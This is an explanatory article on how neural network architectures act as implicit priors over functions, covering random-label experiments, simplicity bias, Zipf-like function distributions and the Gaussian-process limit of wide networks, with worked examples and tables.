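# Neural network architectures as priors: does the right inductive bias explain success on vision and language?

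## What does it mean for a neural network to have a prior?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output, such as the label "frog". Training sets the parameters through gradient descent, which compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a collection of examples, the training data, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples at each step. The measure that matters after training is the test error, which is how often the network is wrong on examples it was not trained on.

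The architecture is the network's wiring plan, which a designer fixes before training starts. In a fully connected network, each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes a sequence of items such as words and computes, for each item, a weighted mixture of the others, with weights that depend on the items.

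Many neural networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to interpolate, or fit every training example exactly. Such a network can interpolate in countless ways, most of which would give useless answers on new inputs, yet trained networks often do well on new inputs. One explanation borrows from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is a modeller's probability distribution over hypotheses before seeing any data. On this account, the architecture acts as a prior because it makes some functions far more probable than others, and this prior happens to suit images and language.

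### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the puzzle hard to ignore. In one experiment, they took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training image's label with one picked at random, which left no relation between images and labels to learn. A convolutional network with 1,649,402 parameters still fitted all 50,000 training images, under the same training settings used with the true labels. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, but it got 85.75% of the test images right.

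Only the labels differed between the two runs. The network memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels without trouble, so a limited capacity to memorise can't be why it generalises. Regularisers, the standard add-ons that discourage overfitting, don't explain it either. The network reached 85.75% without them, and switching on two of them (random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights) raised that only to 89.05%.

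Another comparison from the same experiments bears more directly on architecture. A fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than the convolutional one, also fitted the true training labels perfectly. But it classified only 52.39% of the test images correctly, 33 percentage points below the convolutional network. The small difference in parameter count doesn't explain that gap.

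Models other than deep networks can also fit random labels and still generalise from real ones. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) reports this behaviour for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on images of handwritten digits. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reproduced it with Gaussian processes, which have no layers and are not trained by gradient descent in the usual sense. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

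Transformers can also memorise noise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to generalise from, and found that they could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also found that capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, in a set-up where some sequences appeared far more often than others.

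Full-size language models, however, are too small to memorise all their training text. Morris and colleagues cite a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) that take up around 7 terabytes on disk. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model could store less than 4 gigabytes, so it is not overparameterised in the way that an image classifier on CIFAR-10 is. The question of a prior still arises, because the training text does not determine how to continue sentences that nobody has written yet, but the puzzle is sharpest for smaller data sets.

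### Why a learner needs a bias

Fitting the training data is not enough to predict the labels of new inputs, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows with a counting argument. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training data include the correct labels for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could still have any label, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any unseen input and any label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions assign that label to that input. If all the functions that fit are equally likely, each label has probability 1/k, so a prediction is no better than a random guess, however much training data there is.

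One example uses the numbers 0 to 18 as both inputs and labels. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 maps to 0. But 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit those three observations, and equal numbers of them map 0 to each of the 19 possible labels.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the best-known versions in the 1990s. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) summarise them as showing that every learner, whether clever or random, has an accuracy of 50% on unseen examples when averaged over all two-class problems. A learner that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

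It follows that any learner that generalises has an inductive bias: something that makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. The word "bias" carries no reproach here. Without one there is no learning at all, only storage. (Past experience is no way out, because the same count applies to a learner that picks its bias by looking at earlier tasks.)

### The prior over functions

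For a neural network, there is a direct way to turn this bias into a probability. Choose an architecture and a distribution over its parameters, say the one that engineers use to initialise the network before training. Draw all the parameters at random. The network now computes some function f, before it has met any data. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that such a draw yields f. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, write it as an integral:

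P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with parameters θ computes f] · p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution over parameters, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of parameter space, weighted by p, that produces f. Many settings of the parameters can give the same function, and some functions get much larger shares than others. P(f) is an implicit prior because it follows from the choice of architecture and initialisation, whereas a Bayesian statistician states a prior explicitly before seeing the data.

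When training data S arrive, Bayes' rule updates the prior to a posterior. If the learner insists on fitting S exactly, the rule takes a simple form:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

Conditioning on the training set S eliminates the functions that don't fit it and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged, so the posterior keeps the prior's preferences among them. (With noisy data, conditioning reweights functions by how well they fit instead of discarding them.) The denominator, P(S), is the marginal likelihood, the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. It is also the chance that a single random draw of parameters fits the training set, so it measures how well the prior suits those data.

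A training method called guess-and-check samples from this posterior exactly, at least in principle. It draws new random parameters until the network fits the data. Because it uses no gradient descent, any generalisation it achieves must come from the prior. It is too slow to be practical on any sizeable data set.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

Suppose a single unit takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The parameters w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently and uniformly from the interval from −1 to 1. There are four possible inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from inputs to signs.

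Which function the unit computes depends on the relative sizes of its parameters. If |b| exceeds |w₁| + |w₂|, the inputs can't change the sign of the sum, so the unit gives the same output for every input. For three independent magnitudes uniform on [0, 1], the probability that a particular one exceeds the sum of the other two is ∫₀¹ (c²/2) dc = 1/6. The two constant functions, all + and all −, are equally likely, so each has probability 1/12. The same reasoning applies when |w₁| exceeds the sum of the other two magnitudes, in which case the output is x₁ or −x₁, and when |w₂| does, in which case it is x₂ or −x₂.

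That accounts for half of the probability. In the other half, no magnitude exceeds the sum of the other two, so three of the four input pairs give one sign and the fourth gives the opposite. Eight functions fit this description, including AND and OR, and by symmetry each has probability 1/16. XOR, which is + when the inputs differ and − when they agree, never occurs, and neither does its negation.

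| Kind of function | Number | P(f) for each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 1/12 |
| Copies or negates one input | 4 | 1/12 |
| One output differs from the other three | 8 | 1/16 |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0 |

Suppose we observe the label + on three of the four inputs. Two functions in the table fit these data: the constant +, with prior probability 1/12, and the function that is − only on the remaining input, with prior probability 1/16. The marginal likelihood is 1/12 + 1/16 = 7/48, so the posterior probability that the fourth label is + is (1/12)/(7/48) = 4/7. With a uniform prior over the 16 functions, it would be 1/2. The unit's prior therefore mildly favors continuing the pattern, although no one designed it to.

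Suppose instead that (1, 1) is labeled + while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are both labeled −. Of the 16 functions, only AND and the negation of XOR fit these labels, and their prior probabilities are 1/16 and 0. The posterior therefore puts all its probability on AND and predicts − for (−1, −1) with certainty. If the true function is the negation of XOR, this prediction is wrong, and no amount of further data could lead the unit to the right function.

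An architecture defines a prior only together with a distribution over its parameters, so the exact probabilities depend on how the parameters are drawn. If the weights are Gaussian with equal variance instead of uniform, the probability of each of the six favoured functions rises to about 0.108, and that of each of the eight lopsided ones falls to about 0.044. After three + labels, the fourth is then + with probability 0.71.

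Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a result for units like this one with any number n of inputs, each 0 or 1, and no threshold term b. The number of input patterns that such a unit labels 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Only one function labels none of the patterns 1, while the many functions that label about half of them 1 must split the same total probability. On average, then, an individual function with very unequal outputs is much more probable than one with balanced outputs. Adding a threshold term strengthens the effect.

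### Ruling out and disfavouring

The zero in the last row of the table means that the unit can't learn XOR, whatever labels it sees. The gap between 1/12 and 1/16 only makes AND less likely before any labels are seen, and three labels were enough to make AND certain.

Wilson and Izmailov base their account of generalisation on this difference. They define a model's support as the range of data sets to which it gives non-zero probability, and its "inductive bias" as how it spreads probability within that range. Both count as inductive bias in the wider sense used above. They advise making the support as large as possible and relying on how the probability is spread. A straight-line model has too little support because it cannot represent a curve. A huge fully connected network may have ample support but spread its probability so thinly over possible data sets that ordinary images get very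 little.

A soft inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others that rules none of them out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with a very high-order polynomial, fitted with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's order. If the data lie on a line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are noise, the polynomial fits them using its high-order terms. This reproduces the result of the random-label experiment in a much simpler model.

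Wilson gives the convolutional network as an example of a hard constraint. It is a fully connected network with the connections between distant points removed and the remaining weights forced to be equal across positions, so it cannot represent many functions on images. Zhang and colleagues' network still memorised random labels for 50,000 images, so the constraint left at least one function that fit that arbitrary labelling. The constraint alone therefore cannot explain why the network generalised when trained on the true labels. Some preference among the remaining functions must also have contributed.

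The marginal likelihood shows such a preference. In the small unit, three + labels had marginal likelihood 7/48 and the pattern +, −, − had 3/48. The unit can fit both, but a random draw is more than twice as likely to fit the first. Wilson and Izmailov found on CIFAR-10 that the prior of a full-scale model can also allow for noisy labels while favoring structured ones. As they altered more of the labels, the marginal likelihood of their models fell, even though the models could still fit the data.

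### What "simple" means

The most probable functions in the small unit were also the easiest to describe, and many researchers take this to be the general rule. To make this precise, theorists usually measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given object. A function that assigns one of two labels to each input in a finite list can be written as a string of bits, one per input. If each input consists of seven yes-or-no values, the string has 128 bits. A very short program can print 128 ones, but a typical string has no description much shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues quote a counting argument showing that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by even eleven bits.

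No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use compressors as stand-ins. In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues use a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives low values to repetitive strings. A simplicity bias is then a preference for functions with short descriptions under the chosen measure.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be described as a simplicity bias, because one can always invent a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the functions the prior favours. The claim that a network "prefers simple functions" is therefore informative only if the measure of simplicity was chosen independently of the network.

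### Three claims that can come apart

Mingard and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of overparameterised networks to the architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data. Explaining that success by a prior involves a separate claim about each of these, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

The claim is that the architecture's prior is far from uniform. If P(f) were uniform, the counting argument would apply and the network would do no better than chance. Mingard and colleagues tested that case with a baseline learner that saw 64 of the 128 possible inputs to a Boolean function of seven variables, then picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted. It performed at chance on the remaining inputs. The small unit's prior was only slightly uneven, but for a modest deep network on the same seven variables, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018)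 estimated in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude.

Training must also reach each function in proportion to its posterior probability. Guess-and-check, which draws random weights until they fit the data, does this by construction. Gradient descent starts from a random draw but then changes the weights, and the definition of P(f) doesn't guarantee that it follows the posterior. It may well have a bias of its own. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest weights, a result that depends on the algorithm as much as the model. Researchers are still investigating how much of the bias comes from each; *Deep lifts* (2026) cites work in which widening a network helped SGD but did not help random draws that fit the data.

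Finally, the prior has to fit real data, and studying networks alone cannot show whether it does. Suppose the small unit is given three labels and predicts the more probable value for the fourth. With the same prior and updating rule, its accuracy depends on the target. If the target is equally likely to be any of the 16 functions, the unit is right half the time, as the no-free-lunch theorems require. If the target is drawn from the unit's own prior, the unit is right 5/8 of the time. If the target is XOR or its negation, the unit is always wrong.

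In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) think most current explanations are weakest on this point. They argue that calling a network's preference "simplicity" makes it sound like an application of Occam's razor, when it is a substantive assumption about which functions are good. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to low error on new data. Goldblum and colleagues find that the labels in real data sets compress far better than random labels would. This rules out the uniform world of the no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't establish whether the structure in photographs and sentences is the structure that a convolutional network or a transformer prefers.

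## How is an architecture's prior measured, and what does it favour?

Researchers can calculate the prior over functions by hand for a single unit with two inputs. For larger networks, they estimate it by drawing many random sets of parameters and counting how often each function appears.

### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this in 2018 with a fully connected network that has seven inputs (each 0 or 1), two hidden layers of 40 units and a single output. Each hidden unit passes the weighted sum of its inputs through an activation function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without an activation function, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula.

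Researchers draw every weight and threshold from a chosen distribution. They run the network on all 128 possible inputs in a fixed order and record its outputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones, which identifies the function. They then repeat the process with newly drawn parameters. They estimate P(f) as the share of draws that produced f's string.

There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat a string. But some functions came up over and over. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency and found that a function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common function turned up about a tenth as often as the first. This pattern is known as Zipf's law. The relationship hardly changed when they varied the variance of the parameter distribution or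 whether it was Gaussian or uniform.

The estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude comes from extending this curve to all 2¹²⁸ functions. Ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion, so at most ten of those orders of magnitude are observed and the rest are extrapolated. Even over the observed range, the distribution is very far from uniform.

### Why the probable functions should be simple

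Valle Pérez and colleagues also proposed a rule for which functions come out on top, adapted from earlier work by Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of the function f. The constants a and b vary from one network to another, but for a given network they are the same for every function. If a is 1 and b is 0, a function of complexity 10 has a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and a function of complexity 100 has a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁰.

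The reasoning comes from a result in information theory called the coding theorem. Suppose you want to send someone a function that a random network has produced. An efficient code reserves its short codewords for likely functions, and a function of probability P(f) needs a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The receiver can reconstruct the codebook alone: given the architecture and the distribution over parameters, a program can run through the possible parameter settings and tabulate P(f). A description of the network followed by the codeword is therefore a complete recipe for printing f. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest recipe, so

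K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + the length of the network's description

Rearranging this gives the bound with a = 1. A function can be very probable only if it has a short description. The description of the network itself stays short even when the network is huge, because it gives only the architecture, such as "ten layers of 40 units", and not the weights. On this argument, adding parameters need not weaken the bias.

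In practice, Lempel–Ziv compression stands in for K(f), and the constants a and b correct for some of the difference. The algorithm reads the 128-bit string from left to right and adds a phrase to a dictionary whenever it finds one it hasn't stored. A string of 128 ones needs far fewer entries than a string of coin tosses. The method detects little besides repetition, so it assigns high complexity to the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them.

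The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can lie far below it, and even a uniform prior satisfies it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that a network is biased, only that any bias will follow the formula. The argument is also about long strings, and a function of seven inputs is a string of only 128 bits, the length of sixteen characters of text. Describing a neural network in any ordinary programming language takes more than that, so the leftover constant outweighs K(f), the theorem guarantees nothing, and the evidence for bias has to come from the counting.

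The counts did agree with the bound. In a sample of 10⁸ draws, every function with a high probability had a low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Probability also tracked the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, and two measures of how readily the output changes when an input does. This partly answers the objection that any prior favours simplicity under some measure, which *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also raises about this line of work. Nobody designed these measures around neural networks, and a network could have failed the test. (Some do, as it turns out.)

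For larger networks, counting how often each function appears doesn't work because no function ever appears twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, drew random parameters for a four-layer convolutional network, and estimated the probability of each resulting set of labels with a Gaussian-process approximation. They measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely class boundaries are packed around the images. The more probable labellings again had lower complexity.

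Simple functions get large shares of parameter space because, when a function needs only a few of a network's units, the remaining weights can vary more freely without changing it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof, based on similar reasoning, that in wide networks a disproportionate share of parameter space goes to functions that much narrower networks can also compute.

### Turning the bias down

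If every network prefers simple functions and every network generalises, some property other than that preference could explain the generalisation. The earlier work left this possibility open. To test it in their 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues needed a network whose bias they could adjust.

The prior of a network that uses tanh, an S-shaped activation function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, can be adjusted by changing σ_w, the scale of the random weights. When σ_w is small, similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. When it is large, small differences grow at every layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs, a condition physicists call chaotic. Changing σ_w has little effect on ReLU networks, because larger weights mostly rescale the output without changing its sign.

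The networks had ten layers of 40 units, enough to express all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven Boolean variables. Mingard and colleagues raised σ_w from 1 to 8 and took 10⁸ draws at each setting. At σ_w = 1, the prior looked much like that of a ReLU network. The preference for functions of low Lempel–Ziv complexity weakened as σ_w rose.

They then trained the networks on target functions of different complexities. For each target, they showed a network the correct output for 64 of the 128 inputs, trained it with a variant of SGD until it made no errors on those, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points per target. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. The networks with σ_w = 1, which had the stronger bias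 towards simple functions, usually learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned a more complex one.

Another experiment compared the bias toward simple functions with the standard way to prevent overfitting, which is to limit what a model can express. The researchers used a training set of 100 inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity ceiling. For a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training set, the error grew steadily as the ceiling rose above the target's complexity. For the network with σ_w = 1, the error hardly changed, because the network almost never found complex solutions. In 10,000 samples, that network produced no solution with a Lempel–Ziv complexity above about 70, while the σ_w = 8 network produced none below about 70.

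Raising σ_w changes how gradient descent proceeds as well as the prior, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the prior's effect. But Mingard and colleagues could also predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, by multiplying the prior by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. This result from one small system doesn't establish how far the agreement extends.

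### The cancellation

The network with σ_w = 8 is still strongly biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Why isn't that bias enough?

A random network can be less likely to compute any particular complex function than any particular simple one and still often compute a complex function, because there are so many of them. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. The probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K is that number times the probability of each function. If each has a probability near 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The counts for σ_w = 1 fit this case, since their distribution over complexity was nearly flat. If the probability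 of each function falls more slowly, say as 2^(−αK) with α below 1, the growing number of functions outweighs the fall and most random networks compute complex functions.

We can roughly estimate how this affects learning by assuming that each wrong function independently matches each training label with probability 1/2, so it fits all m labels with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The true function, of complexity T, always fits them, and it outweighs all the wrong ones combined once m exceeds about αT + (1 − α) × 128.

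| Strength of bias, α | Weight at K = 100 relative to K = 10 | Labels needed for a target of complexity 10 | Labels needed for a target of complexity 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.9 | about 500 | 22 | 103 |
| 0.5 | about 4 × 10¹³ | 69 | 114 |
| 0 (uniform) | about 10²⁷ | 128 | 128 |

With 64 labels, only the first two of the four learners would find the simple target and none would find the complex one, which matches the pattern in the experiment. The individual numbers are only rough estimates, because the coin-toss assumption is crude (a function that differs from the target on one input will usually survive) and Lempel–Ziv scores are not exact counts of bits.

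A simplicity bias can also be too strong. With α above 1, complex functions become hard to find even when they are needed to fit the data. Mingard and colleagues couldn't test this case because they found no way to make their networks' simplicity bias much stronger.

The cancellation also accounts for Zipf's law. A function of complexity K has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ. About 2ᴷ functions are at least as simple, so its rank is about 2ᴷ, and rank times probability stays roughly constant. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports the same curve for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, transformers, and graph neural networks. Each test drew 10⁸ sets of parameters and recorded how the network split 20 or 100 inputs into two classes. The inputs included clothing photographs, CIFAR-10 images and random data.

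That result doesn't show which functions these architectures favour, because the curve would look the same if the functions were shuffled among the ranks. A convolutional network and a fully connected one can both follow Zipf's law while ranking quite different functions highest, so the shared curve can't explain the gap of 33 percentage points between two such networks on CIFAR-10. Mingard argues that a Zipf-like prior may be necessary for good learning but isn't sufficient.

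### The objection that seven variables are a toy

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Communications* published for the 2025 study, Reviewer 2 called a ten-layer network of width 40 on seven Boolean variables "extremely unrealistic" and said a more honest title would have limited the claim to that network. The reviewer also considered the image experiments too preliminary to support a broader claim.

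Mingard and colleagues replied that the simplicity was deliberate. They compared their system to the Ising model, a grid of interacting up-or-down arrows that physicists use to study magnetism although no real magnet is so simple. With half the inputs in the training set, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit the training data, most of them useless, so it still needs explaining why networks don't overfit. They also pointed to calculations for infinitely wide networks that gave very similar results, and added a test with 128 Boolean variables, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not complex ones, and a network with a slightly larger σ_w didn't generalise at all. Reviewer 2 was not persuaded, but two other reviewers recommended publication.

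One of those two, Reviewer 4, had asked whether existing theory already explained generalisation in very wide networks. The reply was that this theory gives the error based on how well a network's inductive bias matches a task, but doesn't explain why they match.

For their tests on real images, Mingard and colleagues used fully connected tanh networks with 2, 5 or 10 layers of 200 units. They trained the networks on 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs until they fitted every example. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST, random networks with a larger σ_w also had more complex decision boundaries. When the researchers scrambled 25% or 50% of the digit labels to make the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had in the Boolean system.

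These results fit the explanation but don't establish it to the same standard. The image networks were too big for the researchers to calculate how well functions of each complexity fit the data, so they argued from the resemblance to the Boolean case. Even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the test images. Mingard and colleagues say they are asking why large networks generalise at all, which they treat as a separate question from why some generalise so much better than others. The reply to Reviewer 2 addresses network size well but the kind of data less well, since a list of seven yes-or-no values has nothing resembling the spatial layout of a photograph.

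### What makes a random network simple

If changing the activation function and weight scale can nearly destroy the bias toward simplicity, then that bias isn't a property of neural networks in general. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the components responsible for it. They gave networks random weights and two continuous inputs, then evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid to produce a small greyscale image of its function. Some of the images show smooth gradients, while others look more like static.

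They scored the pictures' complexity with three kinds of measure. The first breaks the function into waves and takes the average frequency, so rapid variation counts as complex. The second does the same with polynomials of increasing order. The third is Lempel–Ziv compression again, applied to the grid values after rounding them to ten levels. The scores agreed closely.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of a random network |
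|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Lower |
| Layer normalisation | Lower |
| Residual connections | Lower |
| Width | None |
| Larger weights | Higher, except with ReLU |
| More layers | Higher, except with ReLU |
| Multiplying internal signals together | Higher |

Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks without layer normalisation or residual connections were simple at every depth and weight scale they tried. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose steeply as the weights or the number of layers grew. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removes the effect of large weights. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, kept complexity close to its minimum for every activation function at any depth.

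They also built a network with no preference among frequencies by making its parameters the strengths and offsets of a fixed set of waves. Random versions of it looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it as easily as any other network, but they found it practically useless, as expected from the counting argument against unbiased learners.

Mingard and colleagues had proved in 2019 that, for infinitely wide ReLU networks, adding layers strengthens the bias towards functions that give nearly every input the same output. The two findings are compatible because depth seems to amplify whatever each layer already does. It makes outputs more alike across inputs with ReLU, and more chaotic with tanh and large weights. In the tanh case, the prior becomes uniform over functions in the limit of infinite depth, according to Mingard's thesis.

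In a transformer, attention, the step that mixes information between words, raises complexity by multiplying internal signals together. Layer normalisation, residual connections and an activation function close to ReLU lower it. To measure the net effect, Teney and colleagues used an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They drew random weights, supplied one random token, and had the model extend it by 100 tokens, always taking the most probable next one. They averaged the Lempel–Ziv complexity over 1,000 such sequences.

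The sequences were fairly simple, as Goldblum and colleagues had also found. They became even simpler when ReLU replaced the standard activation function, and more complex with tanh or sine, or when the signals inside the normalisation layers were scaled up. The same components therefore matter in transformers as in plain networks. The experiment shows that an untrained transformer is far from neutral, but not that it favours language, because the simplicity is mostly repetition, and a model that repeats itself is very different from a model of English.

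Teney and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with similar complexity scores produced visibly different patterns, and that on some tasks a network of suitable complexity still failed to generalise. They suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular because engineers kept what worked on real data. The follow-up paper *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that activation functions learned specifically for image tasks are almost identical to the standard ones.

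### Simple functions that random networks avoid

More recent work on Boolean functions shows more clearly what the networks disfavour. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied a two-layer network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one condition, such as "x₁ is on and x₃ is off", and the output indicates whether any condition holds. Every setting of the weights therefore corresponds to a logical formula. A natural measure of a function's complexity is the length of its shortest formula, which equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights that can produce the function. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a far more general relation: the smallest weights that let a network produce a string scale with the string's Kolmogorov complexity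 divided by its logarithm. The theorem does not address how often random weights produce the string.

With four inputs there are 65,536 functions, and 10⁸ draws found all but 631 of them. The constant functions were the most common, as expected. But functions of equal complexity could differ widely in probability, and the parity functions had the lowest. Parity is 1 when an odd number of the chosen inputs are 1. With two inputs it is XOR, which the single unit in the earlier example cannot compute. Random networks rarely compute parity even though it is easy to state in words and a short program can compute it, which is possible because the bound is one-sided.

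The bias also affected learning. Mingard describes runs with seven inputs and a sampling algorithm that closely approximates Bayesian updating. The network eventually learned the parity of up to four inputs but never beat chance on six or seven, and for all seven, more training data made test accuracy worse. Flipping any single input reverses the parity of all seven, so an unseen example's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label. A network that favours similar answers for similar examples is probably misled more often as it sees more of those neighbours.

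Architectures may differ in how strongly they avoid such functions. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and fully connected networks on parity functions with some of the labels flipped at random. The transformers coped better with the noise but struggled to learn parities over many inputs, even with plenty of data. The fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern. Paren reads this as evidence of a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The experiment is weaker evidence about the prior than a count of random networks would be, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, used a different learning rate, and trained with regularisers that the fully connected networks lacked. In some runs more data lowered the transformers' accuracy, which Paren traced to slower training.

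## When can the prior be written down exactly?

Sampling random networks reveals only the functions common enough to appear in the sample. But as the hidden layers widen, the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process, and a short calculation gives the exact prior at infinite width.

### Why wide networks become Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units. Its output on an input x is

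f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w_N h_N(x)

Here hⱼ(x) is the signal from hidden unit j, and wⱼ is its weight. If all the parameters are independent random draws, f(x) is a sum of N independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian distribution as N grows, whatever the distribution of the terms, as long as their variance is finite. The weights need a variance proportional to 1/N, or the sum would keep growing with the width. By the same theorem, the joint distribution of the outputs at several inputs also approaches a Gaussian, so in the limit the prior is a Gaussian process.

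Radford Neal showed in 1994 that the prior of a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to deep networks, as did a separate group led by Alexander Matthews. The same argument applies at each layer. If the signals entering a layer are Gaussian and independent across units, each unit in the next layer adds up many independent terms, and that sum is also close to Gaussian.

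A Gaussian process with mean zero is determined by its kernel, K(x, x′), which is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ over random draws of the parameters. A network with millions of weights therefore reduces to this one function. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, describe this as turning an implicit prior into an explicit one. Anyone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution can compute the kernel, even though nobody chose it. They add that Greg Yang has since proved the same result for networks that use attention.

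### The ReLU kernel, worked by hand

Suppose the inputs have length 1, the units use ReLU and have no thresholds, and the weight variance is 2/N, which keeps the average size of the signals constant from layer to layer. Only the angle between two inputs then matters. If the signals for two inputs have correlation cos θ at one layer, their correlation at the next is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

The underlying integral comes from a 2009 paper by Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues give it in this form in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019), which analyses how untrained networks can restore damaged images.

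Two inputs at right angles have θ = π/2 and a correlation of 0. Since sin θ = 1 and cos θ = 0, the formula gives a correlation of 1/π, or 0.318, after one hidden layer. That corresponds to an angle of 1.247 radians, so the correlation after a second layer is (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π = 0.494. After a third layer, it is 0.605. If the sign of the output decides the class, a random network puts both inputs in the same class with probability 1 − θ/π, where θ is now the angle for the output.

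| Hidden layers | Correlation of the outputs | Probability of the same class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

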